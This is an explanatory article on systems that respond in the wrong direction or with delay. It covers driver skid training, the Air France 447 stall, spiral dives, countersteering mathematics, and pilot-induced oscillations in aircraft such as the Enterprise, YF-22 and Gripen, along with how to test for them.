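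A common explanation is that courses improve drivers' confidence more than their skill. Suppose a course makes people 10% less likely to crash on each slippery kilometre, but they then drive 25% more of those kilometres. They will have 12.5% more crashes on slippery roads (0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125). *Measuring car drivers' skills*, an economic model of driving, interprets the Norwegian results as showing that drivers had overestimated the danger before the course, and that the course reduced their sense of risk more than it reduced the actual risk of skidding.

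The best direct evidence comes from an experiment by Gregersen, which the International Road Federation's *Training Drivers To Have The Insight To Avoid Emergency Situations* (2014) describes. Gregersen randomly gave people either 30 minutes of training in emergency braking and avoidance or 30 minutes designed to show them how limited and unpredictable their skills were. A week later, the first group rated their own skill higher, but the two groups performed equally well. The contrast between the two Norwegian courses also fits. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, notes that the course on darkness taught people to recognise danger, while the one on slippery roads taught them to handle the car. But SWOV treats overconfidence only as a hypothesis, because the Norwegian study could not show why the results differed.

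The strongest reply comes from Finland, which made skid training compulsory in 1990. An early study found higher crash rates on slippery roads afterwards. Katila and colleagues (2004), in *Does increased confidence among novice drivers imply decrease safety*, then sent questionnaires to 41,000 new drivers, half licensed before the change and half after, and about three-quarters replied. They found no effect on slippery-road crashes. In a smaller survey, the trained drivers were more confident and less afraid of slippery roads. Katila and colleagues argue that confidence isn't dangerous in itself, and that what matters is how drivers use their skills. The course raised drivers' confidence even though, according to *The effectiveness of advanced driver training*, a review of 82 publications for New Zealand's transport agency (NZTA), it was supposed to teach them to avoid slippery roads without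 making them more confident.

Too little practice is another explanation, and both may be right. SWOV's *How useful is additional training after driving licence acquisition?* argues that skid courses are too short to make complex and sometimes counterintuitive actions automatic. This agrees with the joystick experiments, in which people needed thousands of movements to master a reversed control. Too little practice explains why a course might not help, but for a course to do harm, drivers must also change when, where or how fast they drive.

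How much harm the courses do is uncertain. The International Road Federation opposes teaching emergency skills in ordinary driver training, citing a meta-analysis of six studies in which crash rates rose by 12% after special skills training for car drivers and by 45% after training for ambulance drivers. The New Zealand review found that most evaluations of on-road training showed no significant effect or a harmful one, but that many of the studies were weak. Backer-Grøndahl and Ulleberg (2008) studied a Norwegian course tailored to four types of driver and also found no significant effect on crash risk, though with only 169 students. For now, the case for fitting ESC is much stronger than the case for short skid courses, and any course should be judged by later crashes as well as by how well people drive when they finish it.

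### How to find the boundary and test beyond it

A designer or assessor can look for the regime boundary, the point where extra steering stops producing extra turning. On a closed track or in a simulator, they can drive a steady curve, add the same small amount of steering at each of several speeds, and measure how much the yaw rate changes, allowing for the normal change in response with speed. In the wet bend from the Renault experiment, tests at 60, 70, 80 and 90 km/h would span the boundary.

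Once a car is skidding, the test should compare the correction people usually make with a smaller one, the opposite one and none at all, to see which leaves the smallest error a few seconds later. If the front wheels are sliding, less steering will work better. If the rear wheels are sliding, people usually steer in the correct direction, so the test also has to vary how far the driver turns the wheel and when they straighten it. It should continue until the car is under control on a surface with good grip, because the second skid and the swerve from the pavement edge both happen as grip returns.

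Some of the people in the test should not know what is coming. In the truck simulator, 37 of 48 drivers steered when the hazard surprised them, compared with nearly all when they expected it. Those drivers also had no visible sign that the road had become slippery, so a test should record what, if anything, lets the person know that they have crossed the boundary. Steering data collected to train a driving system also needs to include which wheels were sliding. Steering sharply away from the bend can correct a rear-wheel skid, but if the front wheels are sliding, it will take the car off the road as soon as they grip.

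## Checking the direction of effect in flight, and in systems that first move the wrong way

A wing loses lift in much the same way as a tyre loses grip. Its lift depends on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the air flowing toward it. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, explains that at a given speed, lift rises with the angle of attack up to a critical value and then falls. Beyond that value the wing has stalled, and raising the nose any further reduces lift.

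### How a stall feeds itself

Suppose a wing's lift coefficient, which measures how much lift it produces at a given speed, is 1.2 at an angle of attack of 12°, peaks at 1.4 at 15° and drops to 1.1 at 20°. A pilot who pulls back from 12° to 15° increases lift by 17%, but pulling back further to 20° reduces it by 21% from that peak. The aircraft then sinks, so the air meets the wing from further below. This increases the angle of attack even if the nose stays where it is, and lift falls further. Pulling back to stop the descent deepens the stall. To recover, the pilot must push the nose down, perhaps toward the ground, until the angle of attack is back below 15°, and only then pull out of the dive.

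Airliners cruise closer to the critical angle than their pilots may realise. In an Airbus A330 flying at 80% of the speed of sound, the normal angle of attack is only about 1.5° below the one that sets off the stall warning. Pilots have no direct display of the angle and judge it from the airspeed, where the same margin is 40 knots (74 km/h) and looks comfortable. Losing 25 knots raises the angle by about 1° in cruise, but near the ground, where pilots practise stalls, losing only 5 knots has the same effect.

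### Air France 447

On the night of 1 June 2009, an A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet (10,700 metres) when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control software switched to a mode without its usual protection against stalling. Two copilots were at the controls while the captain rested.

In the new mode, the aircraft would have stayed almost level without any forward or backward movement of the stick, and the pilot only had to keep the wings level with small sideways movements. But he also pulled back, and within ten seconds the nose was 11° above the horizon. At first the aircraft climbed as expected, at up to 7,000 feet per minute, but it lost speed as it gained height. Without engine power or drag, an aircraft flying at 460 knots would lose about 80 knots in a climb of 3,000 feet. The other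 copilot noticed the climb and asked him several times to descend. The pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but not enough to stop climbing.

Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The pilot applied full power and kept pulling back on the stick. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet with an angle of attack of 16° and then began to fall. When the captain returned, it was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute, and the angle of attack had passed 40°. Just before impact, its nose pointed 16° above the horizon, but it was falling about as fast as it was moving forward. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

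The stall warning made the situation harder to understand. The software rejects the angle-of-attack readings when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work, and without valid readings it gives no stall warning. The warning stopped after 54 seconds because the stall had become so deep that the measured speeds fell below that limit. When the pilot later pushed the nose down, which was the right direction, the readings became valid and the warning returned. BEA found that at least twice he responded by pulling back, and the warning stopped. Anyone who used the warning to judge their corrections would have learned the wrong one, and so would a learning system trained to keep alarms silent. By the time the captain returned, however, it was probably too late to recover.

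The BEA could not establish why the pilot kept pulling back on the stick, but several of its possible explanations concern what he believed about the aircraft. He may have feared flying too fast, since pilots' theoretical training treated high and low speed as equally dangerous. He may also have mistaken the shaking of the stalled wing for a sign of high speed, or shared a common belief that this aircraft could not stall. Just before the long stall warning, a display that guides pilots toward a chosen flight path also reappeared and showed a command to climb at 1,400 feet per minute. In earlier incidents with faulty airspeed readings, almost all the crews who heard the stall warning had considered it surprising and irrelevant, so a different pilot could not have been relied on to respond correctly.

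In May 2026, a Paris appeals court convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the AF447 crash. According to Airways' *Air France Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the court held that the companies should have dealt sooner with known risks, including inadequate pilot training. Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* reports that both companies said they would appeal.

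### What training has changed

Before the accident, the copilots had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew what was coming. Simulators could not reproduce a full stall realistically because their flight data covered only normal flight. The procedure then was to reduce the angle of attack and apply full power at the same time, with little expected loss of height. That expectation is a problem because a pilot trying to save height has a reason not to push the nose down.

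Current training teaches pilots to lower the nose first and accept the loss of height. In summer 2009, Air France added a simulator session covering unreliable airspeed, a stall warning, and high-altitude flying without the usual protections. Since March 2019, US airlines have had to give their pilots simulator practice in recovering from full stalls and other upsets. Since December 2019, European rules have required new airline pilots to take an upset-recovery course that includes flights in a real aircraft. Preparing pilots for surprise remains difficult because trainees soon get to know the scenarios.

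### Spiral dives

Pulling back can also fail when the wing is working well, if the aircraft is banked. Lift acts at right angles to the wings, so at a bank angle of φ, lift L has an upward component of L cos φ and a sideways component of L sin φ, which pulls the aircraft into the turn. At 70°, these components are 34% and 94% of the lift, so pulling back mainly tightens the turn. The outer wing then travels faster than the inner one and produces more lift, which steepens the bank unless the pilot corrects it. Beyond 90°, the lift acts partly downward, and pulling back drives the aircraft toward the ground.

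In cloud, a pilot may not notice that the aircraft is banked, because a steady turn soon feels like level flight. They see the speed rising and the height falling and pull back, then pull harder as the nose drops and the speed rises further. At a bank of 75°, holding height would require lift of 3.9 times the aircraft's weight, slightly more than the 3.8 times that many light aircraft are required to withstand. The pilot should reduce power and level the wings first, then raise the nose gently. The order of the corrections matters as much as their direction, because the same pull can be useful or dangerous depending on the bank.

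*180-Degree Turn Experiment* (Bryan, Stonecipher and Aron, 1954), a University of Illinois study, tested how quickly this happens with 20 pilots aged 19 to 60 who had never flown by instruments. Their total flight experience ranged from 31 to 1,625 hours, according to AOPA, the US pilots' association whose foundation paid for the study. Each pilot flew a Beechcraft Bonanza with an instructor alongside. The pilot wore blue goggles, which together with an amber windscreen blocked the view outside.

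Nineteen of the 20 pilots entered a spiral dive, and the other pulled the nose up toward a stall. The pilots took between 20 seconds and 8 minutes to reach a dangerous condition, such as a bank of more than 45° or a speed above fast cruise. The average was 178 seconds, but seven took 65 seconds or less. The experiment is better evidence of what untrained pilots do than of how long a pilot in cloud has left, although the average has wrongly become well known as a sort of survival time. Bryan and colleagues deliberately chose a difficult aeroplane that none of the pilots had flown solo, loaded it unfavourably and covered the artificial horizon, the instrument that shows bank directly.

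The researchers then taught the pilots a way out, beginning with taking their hands off the yoke. The pilots kept the wings roughly level with the rudder pedals, lowered the landing gear, and set the power and trim to marked positions so that the aeroplane's own stability could settle its speed. Then they turned back with the rudder. After an average of about two hours of simulated instrument flying, including the first test, the pilots succeeded in 59 of 60 trials. In the one failure, the pilot forgot to reset the power and kept descending until the instructor spoke up at about 100 feet. The researchers thought letting go of the yoke was the hardest step psychologically. When they later invited the pilots to try their own ideas, two held on to the yoke to damp the aeroplane's slow swings and made the swings worse, a timing effect covered in the next section.

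These tests came straight after training, so they don't show how long the skill lasted. The method worked by removing a correction whose direction the pilots could not judge, which is possible only if the system can remain stable without it for a while. According to the aviation magazine Flying, broader compulsory training replaced the course in 1960.

### Steering left to turn right

Even in normal flight, an aircraft has a slight inverse response. To raise the nose, the elevator pushes the tail down, so the aircraft sinks a little before it climbs. The water level in a boiler can behave similarly, as a later section explains.

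The bicycle is a familiar example of an inverse response. To turn right, a rider has to lean right, or the bicycle will topple to the left. The rider starts the lean by briefly steering left. The wheels move left while the rider's body carries on almost straight, so the bicycle begins to fall to the right. The rider then steers right, into the fall, and the turn begins. This technique is called countersteering. Plotly's modelling tutorial *Bicycle Control Design in Python/v3* uses it to show how a controller must allow for an inverse response.

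Most riders do this without knowing it, and their conscious beliefs about steering can cause trouble in an emergency. Suppose a motorcyclist sees a pothole slightly to the right and pushes the handlebars to the left to avoid it. The motorcycle moves left at first, but it also leans right, and if the rider keeps pushing, it will soon head right, toward the pothole. Lund University's lecture slides *Bicycle Dynamics and Control* attribute some motorcycle accidents to this effect but give no figures.

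### The size and length of the wrong movement

Engineers describe such systems with transfer functions, formulas in which multiplying by s means taking the rate of change. A simple one with an inverse response is

(1 − s)/(1 + s)²

The denominator stands for two stages of smoothing. If someone makes a push of size 1 and holds it, the smoothing alone would produce an output of 1 − e^(−t) − t·e^(−t), which rises toward 1 at a rate of t·e^(−t). The numerator subtracts that rate, giving

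y(t) = 1 − e^(−t) − 2t·e^(−t)

| Time after the push | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.26 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | −0.17 | −0.21 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.93 |

The output reaches its lowest point at t = 0.5, crosses zero near t = 1.26 and ends at 1. Before t = 1.26, anyone who compares the output with its starting value will conclude that the push went the wrong way. The output rises from t = 0.5 onward, but a person who doesn't know the system can't tell whether it will keep rising. A learning system that scores each correction by its immediate result will also wrongly mark countersteering as an error.

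A faster controller can't remove the initial dip. The factor 1 − s is zero at s = 1, and as a result every stable controller that starts from rest and responds to a new target must satisfy

∫ y(t)·e^(−t) dt = 0

where the integral runs from the start onward. The weight e^(−t) is always positive, so if the output ends above zero it must have been below zero at some point. Early moments also carry the most weight, which means that a fast rise has to follow a deep dip. If the output is to stay within 10% of a target of 1 from time T onward, the dip must be at least

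0.9/(e^T − 1)

The output must first move the wrong way by at least 0.14 times its final change for T = 2, 0.52 times for T = 1 and 1.39 times for T = 0.5. At T = 0.5, it therefore has to go further in the wrong direction than it will finally go in the right one. For a system whose numerator is zero at s = z, z·T replaces T. A skilled operator or a better computer faces the same limit, and only a change to the system itself, such as a different actuator, can relax it.

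The gain also has a limit. If the controller pushes in proportion to the remaining error, with gain k, the loop's characteristic polynomial is s² + (2 − k)·s + 1 + k. For positive k, the error settles only if k is below 2. Above 2, the controller reacts so strongly to the initial dip that the swings grow.

An initial wrong-way response is worst in a system that also falls over by itself. Coller's *The right way to ride the wrong bike* examines a rear-steered bicycle built by Richard Klein and his students. Hundreds of people tried to ride it for a prize that grew over the years, and nobody succeeded. A simple model suggests why. If the mass is one metre above the ground and half a metre from the unsteered front wheel, a small lean grows roughly in proportion to e^(3.1t), with t in seconds. The rate associated with the wrong-way response, z, is twice the speed in metres per second. At about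 1.6 metres per second, the two rates are equal and steering can't stop the fall. At 6 metres per second, z is almost four times the rate of falling, so balancing is possible in principle, but the rider has to get through the slow speeds first.

### Finding the direction by probing

When there is time, the safest way to find the direction of effect is to make a small, reversible push. The tester starts with the system steady, makes the push and holds it until the crossing time has passed. If the crossing time is unknown, the tester should hold the first push until the output stops moving. The tester then removes the push and waits again, because removing it also moves the output the wrong way at first.

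One probe is rarely enough if the measurements are noisy. In the example above, a push of 0.2 should raise the output by 0.13 after three time units. If random variation in the before-and-after comparison has a standard deviation of 0.1, a single probe will give the wrong sign about one time in ten. The average of four independent probes will do so about one time in 200. Alternating the direction of the pushes also helps separate their effect from a drift that would have happened anyway.

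The tester should first push in the direction with more safety margin. In a cruising A330, raising the angle of attack by 2° would exceed the 1.5° margin before the stall warning, while lowering it by 2° would not. The tester also needs a measurement that remains valid throughout. The stall warning on Air France 447 was useless for this because it could stop after a push in the wrong direction.

A test result applies only to the operating regime tested. Testers can't learn what the stick does beyond the critical angle from tests in normal flight, however many they run. They therefore have to repeat the tests at different speeds and loads and with likely faults, such as missing airspeed readings, on a test aircraft or in a simulator with realistic data for those conditions. They should do this before the system enters service, because a pilot in a spiral dive doesn't have time to run a series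 of tests.

### Control without knowing the sign

A controller can also find its way while it is working. In 1983, the mathematician Roger Nussbaum disproved a conjecture that no smooth controller could reliably bring an error to zero without knowing the sign of its own effect. Suppose the error x changes at the rate a·x + b·u, where the controller knows neither a nor b. A common version of Nussbaum's idea is

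u = k²·cos(k)·x

where k increases at the rate x². As long as an error remains, k keeps growing, and the factor k²·cos(k) swings between positive and negative values of increasing size. Sooner or later the push is both in the right direction and strong enough. The error then shrinks, and k stops changing.

To see why this must happen, multiply the equation for the error by x and add up the changes over time:

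x²/2 = x₀²/2 + a·(k − k₀) + b·F(k)

Here x₀ and k₀ are the starting values, and F(k) is the integral of k²·cos(k) from k₀ to k. If k grew without limit, b·F(k) would swing to ever larger negative values and outgrow the other terms, making x² negative, which is impossible. So k must level off, and the error must go to zero.

The error can grow to several times its starting size before the controller eliminates it. With a = 1, a starting error of 1 and k starting at 0, the error peaks at about 2.3 if b is 1, and at about 7.1 if b is −1. In the second case, the controller first pushes the right way but too weakly, then pushes the wrong way for a long time, and finally pushes the right way with enough force. If a and b were known, the controller could use u = −2x/b, and the error would never exceed 1.

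The proof also assumes that the system has no delay, inverse response or noise. Noise is a practical problem because k can only increase. Small random errors can slowly raise k until the sign flips again, even after the controller has found the right direction.

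## Checking delay and size: oscillation between pilot and aircraft

A pilot who knows which way to correct can still make an aircraft swing further and further by correcting too hard or too late. Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation. In the US military standard quoted in the Flight Science & Technology Research Group's *Aircraft Pilot Couplings*, the term covers any sustained or uncontrollable oscillation caused by the pilot's efforts to control the aircraft.

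The term "pilot-induced oscillation" suggests that the pilot is to blame. In the US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997), a committee of aviation experts preferred "aircraft-pilot coupling", partly to avoid that suggestion and partly to include events in which the aircraft veers off without oscillating. The aircraft will usually stay stable if the pilot leaves it alone, so the instability comes from the interaction between them. The committee judged that design flaws, especially in the flight-control system, cause most severe events. It accepted that some are pilot error, when a pilot's way of controlling doesn't suit the task. Analysts can often find a sequence of actions that would have saved the aircraft, but a pilot can rarely find it in time. The committee also suspected that airline pilots blame oscillations on their own poor flying and don't report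 them, which may hide the problem.

Most pilots have experienced mild oscillation of this kind while getting used to a new aircraft. Seven of 15 oscillations during tests of the Saab J-35 fighter in 1960 happened when a pilot was flying it for the first time. In the same year, a T-38 trainer came close to its structural limits. Its automatic damping system had started a small oscillation while the pilot was applying no force to the stick. The pilot switched the system off and tried to steady the aircraft by hand. Within about a cycle, the aircraft was swinging between +5 and −5 g, and later between +8 and −8 g. It recovered when the pilot stopped trying to control it.

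### The crossover model

The standard explanation comes from the American engineer Duane McRuer. Pilots adapt to what they fly, anticipating more in a sluggish aircraft than in a quick one. Different aircraft therefore end up behaving in much the same way once a pilot is controlling them, at least near the frequency that decides whether the loop is stable. McRuer's crossover model describes pilot and aircraft together as

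ω_c·e^(−τs)/s

Dividing by s means adding up over time, and e^(−τs) means a delay of τ seconds. Together, the pilot and aircraft reduce the error at a rate equal to ω_c times the error τ seconds earlier. The crossover frequency ω_c combines the pilot's gain with the strength of the aircraft's response, and a higher value means faster correction. The delay τ includes the pilot's reaction time and the lags in the software, the actuators and the aircraft.

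Now suppose the error swings back and forth ω_c radians per second. At that frequency, the correction that comes back round the loop is exactly as large as the error. The adding-up makes it a quarter of a cycle late, or 90°, and the delay adds another 57.3·ω_c·τ degrees, since a radian is 57.3°. If the total reaches 180°, the correction arrives half a cycle late and feeds the swing that it should oppose. The stability margin is whatever remains:

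margin = 90 − 57.3·ω_c·τ

Take a pilot who corrects at 3 radians per second, roughly one full swing every two seconds.

| Total delay | Margin | Size of each full swing compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 38° | 14% |
| 0.5 s | 4° | 88% |
| 0.55 s | −5° | 115% |

With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a disturbance dies out almost at once. At 0.5 seconds the loop is barely stable, and at 0.55 seconds the swings grow. The pilot has the same skill and corrects in the same way in all three cases.

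The pilot could restore the margin by correcting more gently. With a delay of 0.55 seconds, halving ω_c to 1.5 gives a margin of 43°. But errors then last twice as long, which may be unacceptable to a pilot about to touch down or flying close behind a tanker. Pilots doing precise work also leave themselves little margin. According to the National Research Council, an increase of about 50% in either the pilot's gain or the aircraft's response typically brings the loop to the edge of stability.

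*Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Human Dynamic Behavior* (McRuer, 1995) lists excessive lag, unsuitable gain and sudden changes in the pilot or the aircraft among the main causes of severe oscillations. The crossover model shows how lag and gain combine, but it assumes that the pilot keeps responding to an error. Once an oscillation is under way, pilots may instead move the stick in rhythm with the aircraft, so the model is a better guide to how an oscillation starts than to how it continues. For this reason, *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory* (Klyde, McRuer and Myers, 1995) also analyses a pilot who acts as a pure gain with no delay.

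### When the control surface can't keep up

The delay can also grow while the pilot is flying. An actuator, the device that moves a control surface such as an elevator, has a maximum speed. Suppose the maximum is 20° per second, and the pilot moves the stick smoothly back and forth at a frequency of 3 radians per second.

If the pilot asks for 5° of movement each way, the surface never has to exceed 15° per second and follows closely. At 10° each way, it falls behind in the middle of each stroke but almost catches up by the end, reaching its peak about 0.06 seconds late. At 15° each way, the command reverses before the surface can catch up, so the surface reaches only 10.5° and turns back 0.27 seconds late. Asking for 50% more movement has made the lag more than four times as long.

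On its own, the smaller movement would make the loop more stable because it lowers the overall gain. But the pilot sees a weak response and pushes harder. When the pilot commands 20° each way, the surface still moves only 10.5°, and its delay grows to 0.34 seconds.

The pilot may be unable to feel the control surface lagging behind the stick. In some older aircraft, the stick stiffened when the hydraulic valve reached its stop. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, where electrical signals connect the stick to the actuators, the stick can keep moving freely while the surface lags far behind. Software can add a similar lag through integrator windup. An integrator adds up commands over time, and if it keeps adding after a surface has reached its limit, a reversed command must cancel the surplus before the surface moves back.

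Test pilots speak of a cliff because an aircraft can fly well until moments before it starts to oscillate violently. The National Research Council calculated an example in which rate limiting alone caused such a sudden change, but only if the pilot was already flying with a margin of less than 20°. This helps explain why these oscillations are rare and hard for investigators to reproduce.

McRuer's classification, as the committee adopted it, has three categories of oscillation. In Category I, the aircraft responds in proportion to the pilot's commands throughout, and the oscillation comes from too much delay or an unsuitable gain. In Category II, control surfaces reach their speed or travel limits. In Category III, the aircraft or the pilot abruptly changes behaviour partway through, for example because the software switches modes. Klyde (2022), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control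 Surface Rate Limiting*, considers Category II the most significant threat in fly-by-wire aircraft.

### Enterprise, the YF-22 and the Gripen

The Space Shuttle Enterprise, a test vehicle without working engines, made five free flights in 1977. Its first four landings, on a dry lakebed, went so well that pilots rated its pitch control about 2 on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). On the fifth flight, the pilot tried to land precisely on a concrete runway. *Analysis of a Longitudinal Pilot-Induced Oscillation* (Smith, 1981) describes how the pilot began adjusting the nose to control the rate of descent. The inputs reached more than 20° peak to peak at 3 to 3.5 radians per second, and the elevons, the surfaces that control both pitch and roll, reached their maximum speed of 20° per second. The software gave pitch priority, which left the elevons too little movement to control roll, so the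 Shuttle began to rock from side to side as well. The oscillations lasted more than 12 seconds in all.

The control system may have contributed up to 0.38 seconds of delay. Smith calculated that even 0.1 seconds at least halves the pilot gain needed to start an oscillation. The stick was also programmed to become more sensitive the further the pilot moved it, so a growing swing raised the gain. Powers, in *Low-Speed Longitudinal Orbiter Flying Qualities*, adds that the Shuttle's inverse response to a nose-up command made its height hard to control. Because of where the pilot sat, the pilot could not feel any vertical motion for about half a second. Since the fourth landing, the precision of the task had changed, and with it the speed at which the pilot tried to correct, but nothing about the vehicle had changed that would account for the difference.

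A YF-22 prototype fighter crashed after its response to the controls changed in flight. On 25 April 1992, its pilot flew low over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base and climbed away without trouble. On the second pass, the pilot selected afterburner and raised the landing gear with thrust vectoring, which steers the engine exhaust, still switched on. The test procedures forbade this at low altitude because nobody had designed or analysed the software for it. Raising the gear made the aircraft respond far more strongly to the same stick movement, and it began to pitch up and down about 12 metres above the ground. After four or five swings, it hit the runway. The pilot escaped, but the aircraft was a total loss.

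The horizontal tail swung about 20° each way at 0.67 cycles per second, and its maximum speed was 60° per second. At that speed it could travel about 22° in a quarter of a cycle, so it must have been moving at nearly full speed throughout, and the recording shows the straight-sided wave of a saturated actuator. The pilot first thought something had broken. Investigators found no malfunction, and pilots flying simulators could not recreate the event.

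Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen shows how far the delay can grow. At an air display over Stockholm in 1993, the pilot rolled sharply to level the wings and accelerate past the crowd. The movement took the control surfaces to their travel limit and then their speed limit. The aircraft rolled further than the pilot expected, so the pilot reversed the stick, which demanded still more from the surfaces. The software relied on the same surfaces to stabilise the aircraft, and its stabilising commands stopped working properly. The National Research Council quotes an analysis in which the delay between stick and pitch response rose from less than 0.1 seconds to about 0.8. With a delay of 0.8 seconds, the crossover model limits even a pilot with no reaction time to a correction speed of less than 2 radians per second. The Gripen pitched up steeply and the pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds.

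### Letting go of the controls

The usual remedy is to release the stick or hold it still. Either action sets the pilot's gain to zero, which breaks the loop and lets the aircraft's own stability damp the motion. A released stick returns to neutral, while a frozen one maintains the pilot's current command, so freezing is safer only if that command is reasonable. This remedy worked for the T-38 and is the normal one for small oscillations in an unfamiliar aircraft.

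Pilots find it hard to let go of the controls partly because each push seems like the right response to what the aircraft is doing at that moment. A pilot who thinks the controls have failed also has every reason to try harder. Pilots in severe oscillations often feel disconnected from the aircraft, yet the National Research Council found that many become locked into movements that keep it swinging. Their mistake is harder to notice than pulling back in a stall because they are reacting in the right direction.

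Letting go of the controls may also be the wrong thing to do. A pilot a few metres above a runway can't wait for the aircraft to settle, and for one attached to a tanker, the tanker is in the way. In the Gripen, saturated control surfaces had disabled the stabilisation a pilot would have needed after letting go. Easing off partway may be the best compromise if it reduces the movement enough for the surfaces to keep up.

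A second pilot can sometimes help stop the oscillation. When a C-17 transport rocked from side to side during a landing test in 1993, the copilot opposed the pilot's inputs for two cycles, about 5 metres above the ground, and the crew regained control. On a Boeing 777 test flight the following year, the other pilot's intervention and the nose wheel's contact with the runway together ended an oscillation after touchdown. Opposing the pilot's inputs is risky, however, because a mistimed input adds to the oscillation.

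### Designing the oscillation out

Cutting delay is the most direct remedy, because it restores the margin without making the pilot slower. In fly-by-wire systems, sensors, filters, computers and actuators each add a small delay, which the team responsible may regard as harmless. The National Research Council therefore recommends setting a limit on total delay, dividing it among the subsystems, and checking it again whenever the design changes. In one research helicopter, adding 0.1 seconds of delay to the existing 0.09 worsened a pilot's rating of the aircraft from 5 to 7 and produced a clear tendency to oscillate. The committee noted that the pilot's arm moving with the aircraft might have contributed more than the delay did.

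Engineers have put filters between the stick and the control surfaces in the CH-53E helicopter and the Boeing 777 to remove commands at around three cycles per second, which would otherwise shake the flexible structure. But these filters also delay other commands, which can make a slower oscillation more likely. To avoid rate limiting, the committee prefers to ensure that commands never require the actuators to move faster than they can. To prevent windup, designers can stop the integrator before the surface reaches its limit.

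After the Enterprise flight, NASA used software to reduce the pilot's gain automatically. It estimated how fast the pilot was moving the stick back and forth, and at high frequencies it reduced the effect of large stick movements. Engineers also doubled the stick force, which reduced accidental inputs and made a developing oscillation easier to feel. Powers points out that the software filter didn't much improve the Shuttle's ordinary handling, but it gave some protection against large swings near the ground. NASA also had pilots aim to touch down at a particular speed instead of a particular spot, so they had less need to correct quickly.

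Making an aircraft less sensitive to the stick can be enough, if operators install the change. Pilots of Airbus A320s had about ten similar incidents while landing in gusty winds with the flaps partly extended, and Airbus wrote new software that made the aircraft less sensitive to sideways stick inputs. Neither French nor US authorities made it compulsory at first. In April 1995, an A320 without the new software rocked from side to side for 30 seconds on its approach to Washington. The captain reported that it had rolled 30° without any command. The flight recorder showed a roll of about 15° and 12 large stick movements, most of them as far as the stick would go.

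Some oscillations persist despite repeated attempts to fix them. A Boeing presentation in *Pilot-Induced Oscillation Research*, the conference proceedings compiled by Shafer and Steinmetz (2001), describes a decade of trouble with T-45 trainers that swerved from side to side after landing. A joint Navy and industry team listed 50 possible causes and found no single root cause among the eight most promising. Faster nose-wheel steering improved the handling but did not remove the tendency to oscillate. Automatic damping reduced the lag only for small pedal movements, because it reached its limit when the pilot pressed harder.

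Onboard detection software could warn the pilot or reduce the gain once an oscillation begins. *Evaluation of Rotorcraft Pilot Induced Oscillations (PIO)* (Jones, Alexander and colleagues, 2021) tested a method for helicopters that combines the size and speed of the pilot's inputs with how far the response lags behind them. Both measures are needed because a pilot may move the stick hard in turbulence without any mismatch between command and response. The method suited both the simulator and the research helicopter, but only two pilots, both experienced test pilots, took part. Time is also short, because a detector needs part of a swing to recognise the pattern, and the YF-22 hit the ground after about seven seconds.

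### Provoking it on purpose

Gentle tests can miss the problem. The US Navy tried refuelling an F-14 fighter in flight using a backup control system whose tail surfaces moved at only 10° per second instead of 35°. The team knew this rate limit was dangerous and approached the tanker in careful stages. The aircraft handled very well until it was about 1.5 metres from the basket at the end of the tanker's hose. As the refuelling probe made contact, the F-14 reared up violently and rose above the tanker's tail, banked at 90°, before breaking free.

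A later test with a similar outcome showed that moving closer in stages had not helped because it tested the distance but not the gain. Until the last metre, the pilot had flown in formation with the tanker's body. The pilot then switched to watching the basket and had to be accurate to centimetres, and stick inputs tripled in size.

Tests therefore have to force people to make fast corrections. In the Shuttle tests, pilots approached 46 metres to one side of the runway and had to line up with it from a height of 30 metres. At about 15 metres, the testers added a sudden vertical gust. Pilots rarely face such a landing in service, but in an aircraft modified to fly like the Shuttle, it brought out oscillations that never appeared in normal straight-in approaches. Ground simulators, even those that moved, showed much less tendency to oscillate.

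Boeing's experience with the 777 suggests that a ground simulator can still give useful warning. None of the first five test pilots had trouble landing the aircraft, and the oscillation appeared on the 35th landing. Engineers then asked pilots to hold an exact nose angle while rolling along the runway, which reliably exposed the weakness. In the ground simulator, the same weakness made pilots work harder and perform less accurately, but it caused no obvious oscillation.

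Saab's "klonk" test doesn't depend on a pilot's reactions. The tester moves the stick fully one way and fully reverses it each time the nose reaches the end of its swing, while also commanding rolls. After perhaps ten reversals, the tester checks that the aircraft is still stable and controllable. The test is meant to expose the build-up of lag that surprised the Gripen's pilot. The National Research Council rejects the objection that no pilot would make such inputs.

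Engineers can use numerical limits to screen a design before anyone flies it. Jones and colleagues treat a helicopter as prone to oscillation if its phase delay, a measure of how quickly lag increases with the speed of the inputs, exceeds 0.19 seconds, and as possibly prone above 0.14. Such limits work best when the response stays in proportion to the command, so they are of little use for predicting what happens when an actuator saturates or the software changes mode. Jones and colleagues also point out that helicopter test programmes do not formally evaluate these oscillations, and that testers investigate further only if one occurs.

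### A check for any system that people correct

The calculation for a pilot also works for someone steering a robot by camera or operating a crane by remote control. An assessor should first measure the total delay from the appearance of an error to the visible effect of the correction, including delays from the display, the person's reaction and the machine. They should then repeat the measurement with the largest and fastest inputs people can make, because a test with gentle inputs would have missed most of what happened to the Gripen.

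The next step is to compare that delay with how fast people correct. If the delay is left out of the crossover model, a person removes about 63% of an error in 1/ω_c seconds. If that time equals the total delay, the phase margin is 33°. If that time is shorter than about 64% of the delay, the swings grow. People should therefore take at least as long as the total delay to remove most of an error, and longer if the delay can vary.

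Suppose a robot's camera, network and motors take 0.35 seconds and its operator needs 0.25 seconds to react, for a total delay of 0.6 seconds. An operator who tries to remove most of an error in half a second has a phase margin of 21°. If network congestion adds another 0.2 seconds, the loop becomes unstable. The designer could shorten the delay, make the robot less responsive when the network slows down, or let the operator choose a destination and leave the steering to the robot. Systems with an inverse response need a wider margin than this rule gives.

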